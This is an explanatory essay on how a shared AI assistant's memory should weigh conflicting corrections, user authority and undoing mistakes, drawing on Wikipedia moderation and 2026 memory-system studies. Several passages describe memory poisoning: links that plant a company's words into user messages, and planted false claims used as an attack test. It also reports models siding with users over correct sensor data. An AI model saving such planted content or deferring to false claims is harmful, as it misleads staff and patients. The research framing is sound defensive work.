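SAFE-Mem assumes that nobody else can alter a user's messages, but the links Microsoft found violate that assumption. They put a company's words into the user's message, so the message does contain a request to remember those words, which can be copied. To stop these links, the software would also have to record which words the user typed.

SAFE-Mem also gives users authority only over themselves. This would stop a new receptionist from permitting unchecked quotes for everyone, but it would also stop the manager from setting rules for the desk. A workplace would have to add a record of who has authority over whom. A user who is mistaken keeps full authority, so SAFE-Mem would accept a hygienist's wrong claim about a dose as readily as a correct one.

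### When a person contradicts a sensor

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tests what models do when a user contradicts a sensor. In one case, motion data from a wearable device indicates that the user is walking, but the user says they are sitting. Four open models chose among four possible answers, and the researchers built the cases so that the sensor was always right.

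With raw motion data, the models chose the user's answer in 90% to 100% of cases and the sensor's in less than 2%. With logs from a smart home, which included room names, they chose the user's answer in 63% to 92%. With labelled health readings, such as a resting heart rate beside the person's normal one, they chose it in at most 15%. In 30% to 83% of the cases with health readings, they picked an answer that neither source supported, so they didn't reliably follow the readings either.

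Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the format of the data, not deference to people. One model had received no training to follow instructions or please users, and it still sided with users against the motion data. Two of the models also did poorly when they saw only the sensor data, with nobody contradicting it. They answered between 29% and 41% of questions correctly across all types of data, while guessing would give 25%. A model that can't interpret sensor data has little to rely on except the user's statement.

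The models had only 4 to 35 billion parameters, so the figures don't predict how the strongest current models would do. The largest did better with the smart-home logs, choosing the sensor's answer in 37.5% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for the others.

A dental practice could have this problem with its steriliser. If the machine logs a column of temperatures and a hygienist types "that load is done", the assistant may save the hygienist's version because it can't make sense of the log. In the experiments, translating readings into descriptions raised one model's accuracy from 4% to 15.5% but did not improve another's. It would be safer for an ordinary program to compare the temperatures with the required one and give the assistant the result.

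Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sensor data shouldn't always override what a person says. Sensors can drift or fail, and people are a better source than any device on their own pain, tiredness or mood. The operator should decide in advance which source has priority on each subject, so that the format of the data doesn't determine this by accident.

### Wikipedia's user rights and protected pages

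Wikipedia doesn't check editors' job titles when deciding who may change what. The English Wikipedia lets anyone edit most pages and restricts editing on a small share, with several levels of protection.

| Protection | Who can change the page |
|---|---|
| None | Anyone |
| Pending changes | Anyone, but most readers don't see a newcomer's edit until a reviewer accepts it |
| Semi-protection | Accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits |
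| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits |
| Full protection | Administrators, whom other editors choose |

The software can verify all of these conditions, but not credentials. An editor called Essjay, for example, claimed to be a professor of religion and used that claim in disputes about articles. In 2007 it emerged that he was 24 and had no advanced degree. He really was an administrator, but that was no evidence that he was a professor.

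Wikipedia also separates control over a page from authority about its subject. Administrators can lock an article, but they have no special say over its content and must support their claims with sources like everyone else. They are not supposed to use their powers to win a dispute they are involved in.

A shared memory could use the same levels, set by subject. Anyone at the practice could change the note on where to find spare gloves. A change to the opening hours could wait for the manager's approval, and only the manager could change the note on checking quotes. Any member can edit the channel notes in Claude Tag, so they are closer to an unprotected page.

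A bad edit to an unprotected note can last longer than one in a popular Wikipedia article, because staff seldom see the notes behind the assistant's answers. Important changes to a shared memory should therefore require approval before they take effect.

### When the junior colleague is right

Ranking corrections by role could silence junior staff who know better than their superiors. Suppose the manager is right about the laboratory's collection times 80% of the time, and the receptionist who takes its calls is right 95% of the time. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the odds that the receptionist is right are

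(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75 to 1

The receptionist is right in about 83% of these disagreements, so an assistant that always believed the manager would usually be wrong.

This is a good argument against using rank to settle facts, but a much weaker one against using rank to decide whose instructions to follow, because the practice has to know who can approve a quote even if somebody else would do it more sensibly.

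Even when an assistant has instructions, it shouldn't discard a junior person's correction. Editors who can't change a protected Wikipedia page can request an edit on its discussion page. An assistant could similarly keep the receptionist's correction as a proposal, send it to the manager with the reason, and tell the receptionist what happened to it. While the proposal is pending, the assistant can give colleagues who ask the current rule and mention that someone has questioned it.

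Sending every proposed correction to the manager doesn't work when the manager made the mistake or benefits from it. If a hygienist reports that the manager's saved instructions skip a sterilising step, someone else, such as the senior dentist, should review the report. The practice should name that reviewer in advance, since a new employee is unlikely to challenge the manager's choice.

Approval takes time, so the assistant should let junior staff stop some actions that they can't authorize. If a receptionist reports that the laboratory's saved bank details differ from those on its latest invoice, the assistant should hold the payment on that report alone. It should change the saved details only after someone with authority over payments has confirmed the new ones by calling the laboratory on a number the practice already had.

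## Corrections that contradict each other

If the laboratory has two bank accounts, its saved bank details and the different details on its latest invoice can both be right. They contradict each other only if it has one account. An assistant that replaces a note whenever a new one differs from it will therefore sometimes delete correct information.

Two notes conflict only when they give different values for the same thing at the same place and time, and that thing can have only one value. If the dental practice has opened a second site, for example, two notes that seem to conflict may describe different sites. The assistant can reconcile most such pairs once it knows the missing detail.

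| Two notes | What is missing | How both can stand |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep answers short" and "Give me the full reasoning" | The speaker | One is the receptionist's preference, the other the senior dentist's |
| "We close at six on Fridays" and "We close at five on Fridays" | The date | Six until the end of November, five since then |
| "Deliveries go to the back door" and "Deliveries go to the front desk" | The site | Each applies at one site |
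| The laboratory's number ends in 42, and it ends in 24 | Probably nothing | They can't: somebody has swapped the digits |

If an older note gives a desk's closing time as six and a newer one gives five, either the desk has changed its hours or the older note's writer misread the sign. *PreCoMem* (2026), a design for an assistant's memory, archives notes that used to be true and lowers the weight of notes that were always wrong. Only the second kind should count against the writer's track record.

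An assistant can keep two notes that seem to conflict only if it has stored the detail that makes them compatible. In their audit of personal agents, Chen and colleagues found that OpenJarvis preserved the limits on only 4% to 11% of the stored proposals that originally had limits. An agent that drops "at the new site" from a note about deliveries creates a conflict that wasn't in what people told it. Hermes still held the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases after users revised something.

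The missing detail isn't always obvious. For *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases in which an invented user's notes support different answers. One user, a firefighter, usually drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays and not on other nights. But the firefighter drank on a Wednesday before a day off and refused a drink on a Friday before an early equipment check. The firefighter's choice depends on whether there is work the next morning, so an assistant that sorted the notes into "weekdays" and "weekends" would give bad advice.

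### Newest wins and highest rank wins

The simplest way to settle a real conflict is to believe the newer note. *FadeMem* (2026) uses a gradual version, in which a new note weakens an older one that contradicts it, and weakens it more the further apart they are in age.

This works well when facts change and the notes arrive in order. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) gave an assistant up to eight reports that a household object had moved, mixed with reports about four other objects. A memory that updated the object's current location whenever a report arrived was right every time. A memory that kept all the reports and worked out their order when someone asked was right 25% of the time after eight moves. Numbering the reports raised this to 64%.

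The newest report in that test was always true, though. In a dental practice, the newest message may come from somebody who has just remembered last year's hours, and its date doesn't show when those hours applied. The rule also lets a fraudster replace a correct fact by writing last, for example by sending an invoice with new bank details.

Deferring to the highest-ranking person works for decisions but not for facts, as the example of the receptionist who takes the laboratory's calls shows. Trusting documents over people has a similar weakness. In another case by Yang and colleagues, a clinic's record forbids ibuprofen for a child. The mother says the paediatrician advised it, and she suspects that the clinic mixed up two patients' files. A daycare log describes the child vomiting after ibuprofen, but the mother doesn't recognize the handwriting. The clinic's record would normally deserve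 more trust, but not if it belongs to another child.

Following the majority of the notes is no more reliable. In the cases that depended on context, the vote was tied 28% of the time, and the margin was one vote or less 71.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues wrote their cases to have no single answer, so any rule that always picks one was bound to do badly. Their results don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

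### A threshold for overwriting

An assistant can defer choosing between contradictory corrections by leaving the old note in place, marked as disputed, until someone settles the matter. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks of waiting.

Let *p* be the probability that the new value is right, *c* the cost of a wrong overwrite and *a* the cost of deferring. If a right overwrite costs nothing, overwriting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Deferring costs *a* whichever value is right. The assistant should therefore overwrite only when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *a*, or

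*p* > 1 − *a*/*c*

If a wrong overwrite is ten times as bad as deferring (*c* = 10 and *a* = 1), the assistant should overwrite only when the new value is more than 90% likely to be right.

A similar threshold applies to dismissing the new value. If wrongly keeping the old value causes a loss of *d*, dismissing the new one has an expected loss of *pd*, which is less than *a* only when *p* is below *a*/*d*. With *d* = 10, the assistant should dismiss the new value when *p* is below 10%, overwrite the old one when *p* is above 90%, and defer in between.

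Take the Friday closing time, with these costs. The saved note gives six o'clock, and a receptionist says five. Suppose that saved notes about opening hours are right 90% of the time, that the receptionist is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of five are

(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1 to 1

That is a probability of 68%, so the assistant should ask somebody. If a second, equally reliable receptionist checked the hours independently and also says five, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or 98%, and the assistant can overwrite the note. An announcement from the manager would also be enough by itself. Until then, the assistant can tell patients to come before five, which is safe either way.

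The stakes are very different for the claim that double the dose of the painkiller is safe. If a wrong overwrite is 10,000 times as bad as having to look up the dose, the assistant should overwrite without checking only if it is more than 99.99% sure the claim is true. Suppose the claim had a 0.1% chance of being true before the hygienist made it. Even if the hygienist is right 95% of the time, that chance rises only to about 2%, so the assistant should keep the dose already in its memory.

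The opposite claim, that the saved dose is dangerously high, needs much less support. Keeping the old value is the more harmful mistake here, so *d* is 10,000 and the assistant should dismiss the warning only if the probability that it is correct is below 0.01%. It should stop giving out the saved dose and check a dosing reference, even if it thinks the person is probably mistaken.

When the stakes are small, asking which correction to follow may never be worthwhile. If the question would be as annoying as a letter in the wrong typeface, the assistant should use the value that is more likely to be right. For a person's own taste, that is normally the newest one.

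Nobody will know exactly how much harm it would do to choose wrongly or to defer the choice, but a rough estimate is enough to distinguish a conflict about a typeface from one about a dose. The harm from deferring also varies, because the tenth question in a day annoys people more than the first, and a wrong note stays in use if nobody ever answers.

### A scoring rule that can abstain

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a program that defers when two claims are too close. The Conflict Resolution Tracer, published in November, doesn't use a language model to choose between claims, so anyone can replay a decision and see which scores produced it. It gives each claim the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

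- recency, which by default halves every 24 hours
- evidence, which depends mainly on the type of source: 1 for a message that the software has verified as the user's, 0.9 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.3 for an AI agent's unsupported statement
- trust, which starts at 0.5 and depends on how often the agent's past claims on the same subject proved right

The program ignores how confident an agent claims to be. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps the existing claim in use and stores the new one as pending.

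Jlassi and colleagues compared the Tracer with a rule that always accepts the newest claim. One test used answers that AI models had extracted from web sources, and another used invented agents' memories. A wrong overwrite occurs when the right value is among the claims but the rule selects a different one.

| Measure | Web answers: newest wins | Web answers: Tracer | Invented memories: newest wins | Invented memories: Tracer |
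|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 89.5% | 20.6% | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Wrong overwrites | 54 | 4 | 777 | 254 |
| Wrong overwrites as a share of decisions | 12.2% | 3.9% | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Decisions that were right | 38.4% | 42.2% | 58.8% | 69.2% |

The Tracer made far fewer wrong overwrites, partly because it decided far fewer cases. Wrong overwrites were also a smaller share of its decisions, so it tended to abstain where the simpler rule went wrong. The improvement in right decisions was statistically significant only for the invented memories. In a third test, on rumours from Twitter, the Tracer was right in 17.7% of its decisions and the newest-wins rule in 16.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

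Whether abstaining so often is worthwhile depends on *c* and *a*. On the web answers, the Tracer made 50 fewer wrong overwrites but left 341 more cases undecided, so it does better if a wrong overwrite is more than about 6.8 times as bad as deferring. For the invented memories, the break-even ratio is about 2.6. With *c* = 10 and *a* = 1, the Tracer does better in both tests. Jlassi and colleagues suggest using this kind of expected cost to set the program's weights and its threshold for abstaining.

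The default settings would be dangerous for the painkiller. A verified message that a hygienist sent today scores 1 for recency, 1 for evidence and 0.5 for trust, an average of 0.83. A dosing reference saved as a document a year ago scores about 0 for recency and 0.75 for evidence, so even with a trust score of 1 it averages 0.58. The program would replace the reference with the hygienist's claim. An operator can prevent this by making recency fade over decades for doses, since a correct dose doesn't go out of date quickly. With both recency scores near 1, the reference scores higher, 0.92 to 0.83.

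The formula also doesn't account for the sender's authority. If the manager and a receptionist both message the assistant about Friday's hours, their messages could get nearly equal scores, even though only the manager can set the hours.

### Weak beliefs and strong beliefs

In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) tested a rule that makes strong beliefs harder to correct than weak ones. The assistant's confidence in each stored belief ranges from 0 to 1. If its confidence is below 0.75, it accepts any correction. Otherwise, it accepts only corrections supported by a separate store of documents. If the assistant has no stored belief on the matter, it accepts whatever the user tells it.

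The September paper reports a test with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 60 facts about capitals and continents. Simulated users made true and false corrections over 120 conversations. Under the rule, the assistant accepted 87.5% of the true corrections and 42% of the false ones. The first figure is high mainly because the assistant often had no stored belief for the correction to contradict. When a correction did contradict a stored belief, the assistant accepted 12 of 27 true corrections (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%).

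The rule therefore resisted most false corrections to stored beliefs, but also more than half of the true ones. How well it distinguishes true corrections from false ones depends on the documents. Cochinescu's store covered 34 of the 60 subjects, and only one entry was out of date. A dental practice has good documents about drugs but may have none about who handles invoices.

Cochinescu acknowledges that the rule lets a hostile user rewrite any weakly held belief without support. This works even if the document store contradicts the user, because the assistant consults the documents only when deciding whether to accept a correction to a strong belief. A simple improvement would be to check them for corrections to weak beliefs too.

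The rule also favours whoever speaks first on matters where the assistant starts with no belief. The assistant stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which makes it a strong belief. If someone falsely tells the assistant that Priya no longer handles invoices, it will then require a supporting document before accepting Priya's own correction.

The rule also needs a good measure of confidence, and the model's own probabilities were a poor one. When they determined how confidently the assistant worded its answers, a right answer got more confident wording than a wrong one only 41% of the time, counting ties as half. When agreement among repeated answers determined the wording instead, the figure was 66%. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on only 60 facts.

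Even if an assistant could measure its confidence in a belief perfectly, it should also consider the harm a wrong correction could do. It should be careful about overwriting even a weak belief about a drug dose, because a mistake could injure a patient. But if someone names their favourite typeface, the assistant can accept that one remark over a strong belief to the contrary.

### Showing the disagreement

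An assistant can also pass both claims to whoever has to use them. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested this in November with three AI agents that share a memory. The agents discuss a question for two rounds, and then a judge model gives the answer. When stored claims contradict each other, one version of the memory passes on only the top-ranked claim, while the other passes on all of them in ranked order, with each claim's writer, trust score and amount of evidence.

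For each of 122 questions, the researchers planted a false claim that contradicted the right answer and dated it 30 days later, so that it looked like the most recent information. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the right one. Agents scored 0.116 when they saw only the top claim and 0.456 when they saw the disagreement. Showing the disagreement also reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 and used only about 2% more tokens.

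This comparison put the version that chose between contradictory claims at a disadvantage, because it ranked the newest claim still in force first, and the false claim was always the newest. A ranking based on better evidence would probably have narrowed the gap.

Showing a disagreement also helps only if the system retrieves both sides. Khan and colleagues first limited each search to 40 stored claims, and in about three quarters of the attacked cases the contradiction never reached the agents. Across all the attacked cases, showing disagreements improved the score by only 0.084. When they raised the limit to 200, the improvement was much larger.

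They also tried an admission rule that scored new claims partly by how well they fitted the existing memory. In a preliminary check, it rejected only 3 of the 122 false claims. Every false claim used names that were already in the memory, but only 53% of the right answers did, so the rule tended to favour the false claims. When the agents could see disagreements, using the rule lowered the score by 0.075. It rejected almost no new claims, and it retired 123 existing ones, some of them true. A supplier's false invoice would likewise fit the practice's memory very well, since the supplier's name is already there.

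These results all come from one model. A smaller effect in the same direction appeared with Wikipedia passages, but it was clear only on questions where the search had found a conflict. Khan and colleagues also found that agents were more accurate when given the whole conversation than with any form of retrieval, though this used about 13 times as many tokens.

A memory system can leave a disagreement open until new evidence settles it. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, two reports put an object in different places, and nothing showed which was right until a later check. Before the check, a system that always accepted the newest report could only have been right by luck. Qin and Lu's system kept both locations, marked them as contested and then recorded the result of the check, after which it answered correctly 97.9% of the time. With a plain archive of the reports, the figure was 57.1%, because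 the model had to work out the history again for every question.

How much of a disagreement the assistant should mention depends on who is asking. If two colleagues have given different closing times for Friday, the assistant should tell a receptionist about both, because the receptionist can find out which is right. It should tell a patient, who can't check, to come before five, the earlier of the two.

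### Asking a useful question

When models see a disagreement, they often fail to ask about it. Yang and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the complete notes for each of the study's cases. Two other models graded the answers on five skills, such as noticing the conflict and expressing suitable doubt. All five models scored lowest on asking for the missing information.

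Models did best when the right answer depended on context, averaging about 15 points out of 20. They scored about 12 when sources disagreed and between 10 and 11 when a person kept changing their habits. One user set up a detailed budget three times and abandoned it after about three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days. Recommending the same budget again follows the user's latest plan but ignores that they keep abandoning it. Asking what makes the budget hard to keep up would be more useful.

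Missing evidence was also a problem, because an assistant can't ask about a disagreement if its notes contain only one side. When four memory systems took their own notes on the conversations, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and the other two in fewer than half.

Yang and colleagues then had models choose a type of response before writing it: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, wait, or suggest a trial the user can easily reverse. With this step, advice matched the evidence better in all three models they tested, though Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little overall. When sources disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to one answer in 40%.

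In the ibuprofen case, the assistant should ask what the paediatrician has authorized and whether the clinic's record belongs to this child. Asking "Which medicine do you prefer?" wouldn't settle anything. At the dental practice, the assistant should ask the manager "Do we close at five every Friday, or only this week?" rather than "Is this note correct?"

### Team Memory and GitHub Copilot

Team Memory, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, controls who can read a shared note, but this doesn't settle which note is right when two conflict. It launched in beta in August 2026 and turns a team's conversations, documents and code into memory that several AI agents can use, according to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026). *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four levels of access: private to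 the item's owner, open to the team, restricted to certain people or agents, or assigned to one agent. New items are private until someone shares them.

Tencent's documentation also covers each item's owner, version and status. But Kerner found no description of how to resolve a disagreement between two agents' memories, or how to correct a fact that other agents have already used. Within hours of the launch, a developer asked whose memory takes precedence when two colleagues' agents record contradictory facts about the same code. If the dental practice used Team Memory, it would have to write its own rule for the Friday closing time.

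GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, settles many such disagreements by checking the code. GitHub (2026) explained in January that Copilot stores each fact about a project with references to the lines of code that support it. In GitHub's example, Copilot notices that a version number must match in three files and saves that rule with the three locations. Before an agent relies on the rule, it opens those locations. If the code contradicts the rule, the agent should save a corrected version.

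An agent makes this check when it needs the note, so GitHub doesn't have to keep the whole memory up to date. The check also handles notes that are true in one version of a project and false in another, because the agent checks the version it is working on.

GitHub tested the system by planting false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but gives no count. A false note that cited relevant-looking code would be a harder test. In a separate trial, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That shows the memory was useful overall, but not how much the checking contributed.

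An assistant can check the code to confirm that three version numbers match today, but not that they have to match, which somebody on the project must decide. Checking the code therefore works better for notes that describe the code than for notes about what the team wants.

Copilot saves shared notes about a project only from the activity of people with permission to change its code, according to GitHub's documentation. Each user's own preferences stay separate, and Copilot doesn't use them when reviewing other people's code. Unused notes disappear after 28 days. Project owners can review and delete shared notes, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

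A dental practice could save each note with a reference to the record that supports it. If a note about Priya included a reference to the staff rota, the assistant could check the rota before sending an invoice to somebody else. The practice has no such record for "patients prefer hour-long appointments" and could check that note only by asking patients.

### Edit wars

Two receptionists who disagree about Friday's hours could keep changing the same note in the assistant's memory without realizing it. Each sees a time they think is wrong and corrects it, so the answer patients get depends on who changed it last.

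Wikipedia's editors have long had this problem, which they call edit warring. The site's policy forbids anyone to undo other editors' work on the same page more than three times in 24 hours. The limit applies to each person, even if they use several accounts. Being right doesn't excuse edit warring, and an editor can break the policy without reaching the limit.

The three-revert rule keeps editors from winning a dispute through persistence, but it doesn't determine which version is correct. The editors have to give reasons and sources on the article's discussion page. If they can't agree, they can ask for a third opinion or invite comments from more people. An administrator may lock the page in the meantime. When reliable sources disagree, articles usually describe both views and attribute each one.

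The policy makes exceptions for serious harm, so editors may keep removing unsourced damaging claims about living people, obvious vandalism and illegal material. They also have wide freedom on their own user pages. An assistant could similarly let anyone suspend a dangerous dose, and let Sam change the instruction "call me Sam" as often as Sam likes.

For other shared notes, the assistant could stop accepting changes once two people have reversed each other's edits, and ask whoever has the authority to decide. The Conflict Resolution Tracer similarly freezes an entry when its value keeps switching back and forth. Even one reversal in a small practice suggests that two people disagree, so its limit can be lower than Wikipedia's.

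The assistant also has to tell people when they disagree, since staff seldom see its notes. Asking "Tom changed this to six yesterday. Do you know why?" would often resolve the disagreement, because Tom might have meant only one particular Friday.

### Where averaging preferences fails

An average is useful when people are estimating the same quantity. If three dentists say a check-up takes 30, 35 and 40 minutes, their errors may partly cancel out, so 35 minutes is a sensible guess.

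Different people's preferences have no shared true value, so averaging them doesn't bring the assistant closer to a right answer. Suppose a receptionist likes answers of about 20 words and a dentist likes about 200. An assistant that averaged the two would give both of them 110 words, which would suit neither. If it kept a separate note for each person, it could give both the length they like. Some preferences, such as what people want to be called, can't be averaged.

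Following the majority has a similar drawback. If six of the eight staff prefer short answers, a shared setting gives the other two the wrong length every time. The practice doesn't have to accept this, since one person can get short answers while another gets long ones.

Averaging can fail even for one person. If the firefighter drinks on half of all nights, the note "drinks a little every night" matches the average but would lead to bad advice before a morning shift.

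Sometimes people have to share one result, such as the wording of a letter to patients. The assistant can then list what people want and why, and the manager can choose. Going with what most people want may be good enough for the style of the letter, but it would be a bad way to order lunch for eight people if one of them is allergic to nuts.

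## Undoing a correction

Suppose a receptionist tells the dental practice's shared assistant, "Tom handles invoices now, not Priya." This is wrong, because Tom only covered for Priya while she was away. The assistant replaces its note "Priya handles invoices" with "Tom handles invoices". Over the next ten days it copies the mistake into its summary of who does what and into a checklist for the end of the month. It forwards six invoices to Tom, who ignores them because he assumes Priya has copies. It also emails the laboratory to ask for future invoices to go to Tom. Priya then wonders why she hasn't received any invoices.

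Priya could ask for four different things when she asks the assistant to undo the correction.

| Degree of undoing | What the assistant does | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the note | Removes "Tom handles invoices" | It has no invoice contact, and the summary and checklist still name Tom |
| Restoring the earlier value | Puts back "Priya handles invoices" | The summary and checklist still name Tom |
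| Withdrawing everything derived from the note | Also withdraws the summary and checklist, then rewrites them | Tom has six invoices, and the laboratory has the wrong contact |
| Repairing what it did because of the note | Also forwards the six invoices to Priya and writes to the laboratory again | One invoice is overdue, and the practice owes a late fee |

Each degree requires more records than the one above it. The assistant only has to find the note to delete it, but it can restore the earlier value only if it kept that value. It needs a record of what it wrote from the note to withdraw the summary and checklist, and a log of which actions relied on the note to repair them. Priya should also make sure that the note itself changes, since taking back a claim in conversation often leaves the note in place.

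### Whether easy undoing justifies easy saving

Wikis let almost anyone change a page because anyone else can change it back. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant's memory:

1. People can undo a mistaken correction with little effort.
2. So a mistaken correction does little harm.
3. Checking every correction first delays the good ones and discourages people from making them.
4. So an assistant should save corrections readily and let people undo the mistakes.

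The second step follows from the first only if the mistake has visible effects, somebody is looking for them, the old version still exists, and little harm is done before the repair. Most of these conditions were not met in the case of the invoice contact. Nothing looked wrong to the receptionist, Tom ignored the evidence, and Priya noticed only because something didn't arrive.

The rule for overwriting a disputed note used a fixed cost, *c*, for a wrong overwrite. In practice that cost grows with time:

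*c* = *hT* + *r*

Here *h* is the harm per day, *T* is the number of days until somebody corrects the note, and *r* is the cost of the repair. If a share *e* of corrections are wrong, and checking one beforehand costs *k* and catches every mistake, the assistant should save without checking when

*e*(*hT* + *r*) < *k*

Suppose one correction in ten is wrong and checking a correction takes 5 minutes. A wrong invoice contact wastes 20 minutes a day and takes 20 minutes to fix. If somebody notices the mistake within a day, saving without a check loses 0.1 × (20 + 20), or 4 minutes, on average, so the check isn't worth making. If nobody notices for ten days, the average loss is 22 minutes, and the assistant should check first. Whether to save without a check therefore depends on how quickly people notice mistakes as well as how easily they can reverse them.

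Noticing a false correction quickly is not always enough. If a patient takes a double dose of a painkiller because of a false note, restoring the old note afterward doesn't help the patient.

### How wikis catch mistakes

Wikipedia meets the requirement to keep old versions. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site records every revision and lets anyone inspect an article's history and restore an earlier version.

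Editors also notice crude damage quickly. In 2004, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave found that half of the mass deletions they studied were undone within about three minutes. Plausible falsehoods can last much longer. In 2005, an anonymous editor falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed in Wikipedia for about four months. The page history made the claim easy to remove, but someone first had to read it and know it was false.

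A mistake is much more likely to be fixed when many people read it. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing and fixing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them will is about 99% with 500 readers and about 8% with eight.

People who share a store of notes seldom see the ones behind the assistant's answers. A private note has even fewer people watching it, since only its owner can inspect it.

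An assistant can partly make up for this by mentioning the note when it matters, for example "I'll send this to Tom, because a note from Monday says he handles invoices." It can also notify the people a note describes. A message to Priya and Tom on the first day would probably have exposed the mistake, because they were the most likely to recognize it.

### Holding edits for review

Some Wikipedias use Flagged Revisions, software that holds edits by new and anonymous users until a trusted editor approves them. In the meantime, readers see the last approved version. The German Wikipedia introduced it in 2008. After a year's trial, members voted 905 to 362 to keep it, according to *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024).

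The 2022 study compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each one adopted the system. It counted edits that readers could see and other editors later reverted. The monthly number of these edits fell by about 1.8 standard deviations among both anonymous and first-time registered editors. The system was therefore very good at hiding bad edits, but it didn't measurably improve the edits people submitted.

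Critics expected the new system to drive newcomers away, but the study found only a small effect. The researchers' model predicted that, before the change, 67% of newly registered editors whose first edits remained unpublished would return within 60 days. The new system reduced this rate by about 2%. Anonymous editors also seemed to contribute less, though the evidence was weak.

The median review delay for edits by people without accounts was two hours on the German Wikipedia, which had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on the Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. A dental practice where only the manager can approve notes could easily have a delay as long as the Russian Wikipedia's. A receptionist's report on Thursday that the desk will close early on Friday is useless if the manager approves it after the weekend.

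The system did not become popular despite its good results. To find out why, Tran, Take and colleagues studied archived discussions and interviewed seven Wikipedia administrators and moderators. Editors kept worrying about the health and growth of their communities, though the evidence for these fears was weak, and the system could clash with existing norms. The software also didn't notify contributors when a reviewer accepted or rejected their edits. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped introducing the system on new wikis in 2017, partly because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

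The English Wikipedia chose a narrower version, pending changes, which holds edits for approval only on selected pages. It tried this in 2010, dropped it the following year and brought it back in 2012. It also seems best for an assistant to require approval only for important notes, such as the invoice contact.

### Newcomers whose edits disappear

Quickly undoing corrections can discourage the people whose corrections a shared memory needs. Before 2005, nearly 40% of Wikipedia's new editors were still active a year later, compared with 12% to 15% after 2007. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traces part of this decline to Wikipedia's stricter quality control and the automated tools that editors used to reject contributions.

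*Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), a summary of the research, reports that the proportion of newcomers who were desirable contributors had not changed since 2006, but editors were reverting more of the work these newcomers did in their first session. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that later newcomers were worse editors.

Later research supports the link between rejection and leaving. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) cites a replication that found similar patterns on 740 wikis hosted by Wikia. In the 2022 study of Flagged Revisions, the odds of returning were about 3.6 times as high for registered newcomers whose first edits got through as for those whose edits did not. That comparison can't establish the cause, because people who make good first edits may already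 be keener. But *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) cites earlier research that found even justified reverts by experienced editors reduced newcomer retention.

A friendlier welcome has done little to reverse the loss. The 2023 study tested a homepage that suggested easy tasks to newcomers, in an experiment with 244,060 people on 27 Wikipedias. The homepage slightly increased the number who made a first edit but had no effect on how many stayed, how much they contributed or how good their edits were.

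A receptionist whose corrections keep vanishing won't leave the practice over this, but may stop making corrections. The assistant would then get no more reports from the person who answers the phone. When somebody reverses a newcomer's correction, the assistant should tell the newcomer who did it and why, and how to object. This seems sensible given the Wikipedia evidence, but explanations might help less than expected, as the homepage did.

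### Keeping the value that a correction replaced

Many memory systems can't restore an earlier value because they overwrite it. Others keep every message and leave the model to work out the current value. When a correction arrives, Qin and Lu's P-Mem sets the new value as current, keeps the old one, and links the new value to the one it replaced. If someone later withdraws the correction, P-Mem follows the link back and makes the old value current again.

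The researchers tested P-Mem in 140 scripted cases. In each, a message gave an object's location, and a false report then said the object had moved. A later message said the report was a mistake, without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the right location in every case, but in none when the researchers switched off its storage of old values.

Graphiti, a memory system that stores outdated facts with the dates when they applied, still held the original location in every case but never restored it, because it had no operation for making an outdated fact current again. With a plain archive of all the messages instead, the model found the original location in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came immediately after the false report, and in 92.0% when 32 other messages came between them.

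P-Mem also gave fewer outdated answers about ordinary changes, such as a runner's new personal best. On 78 questions about facts that had changed during long chat histories, its rate of outdated answers was 10.9%, compared with 19.4% for a system called MemoryOS. The improvement came from a step that compares retrieved messages and drops the older of any two that conflict. Without that step, P-Mem's rate was 23.6%.

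Dropping older messages also removed some that the model needed, and accuracy on the 78 questions fell from 69.2% to 65.4%, still above MemoryOS's 60.3%. On a broader set of 500 questions, dropping them every time lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. A question such as "How many films have I watched?" requires the whole list, but this step treated each new film as a replacement for the last one. Qin and Lu therefore suggest deciding for each question whether to drop older messages.

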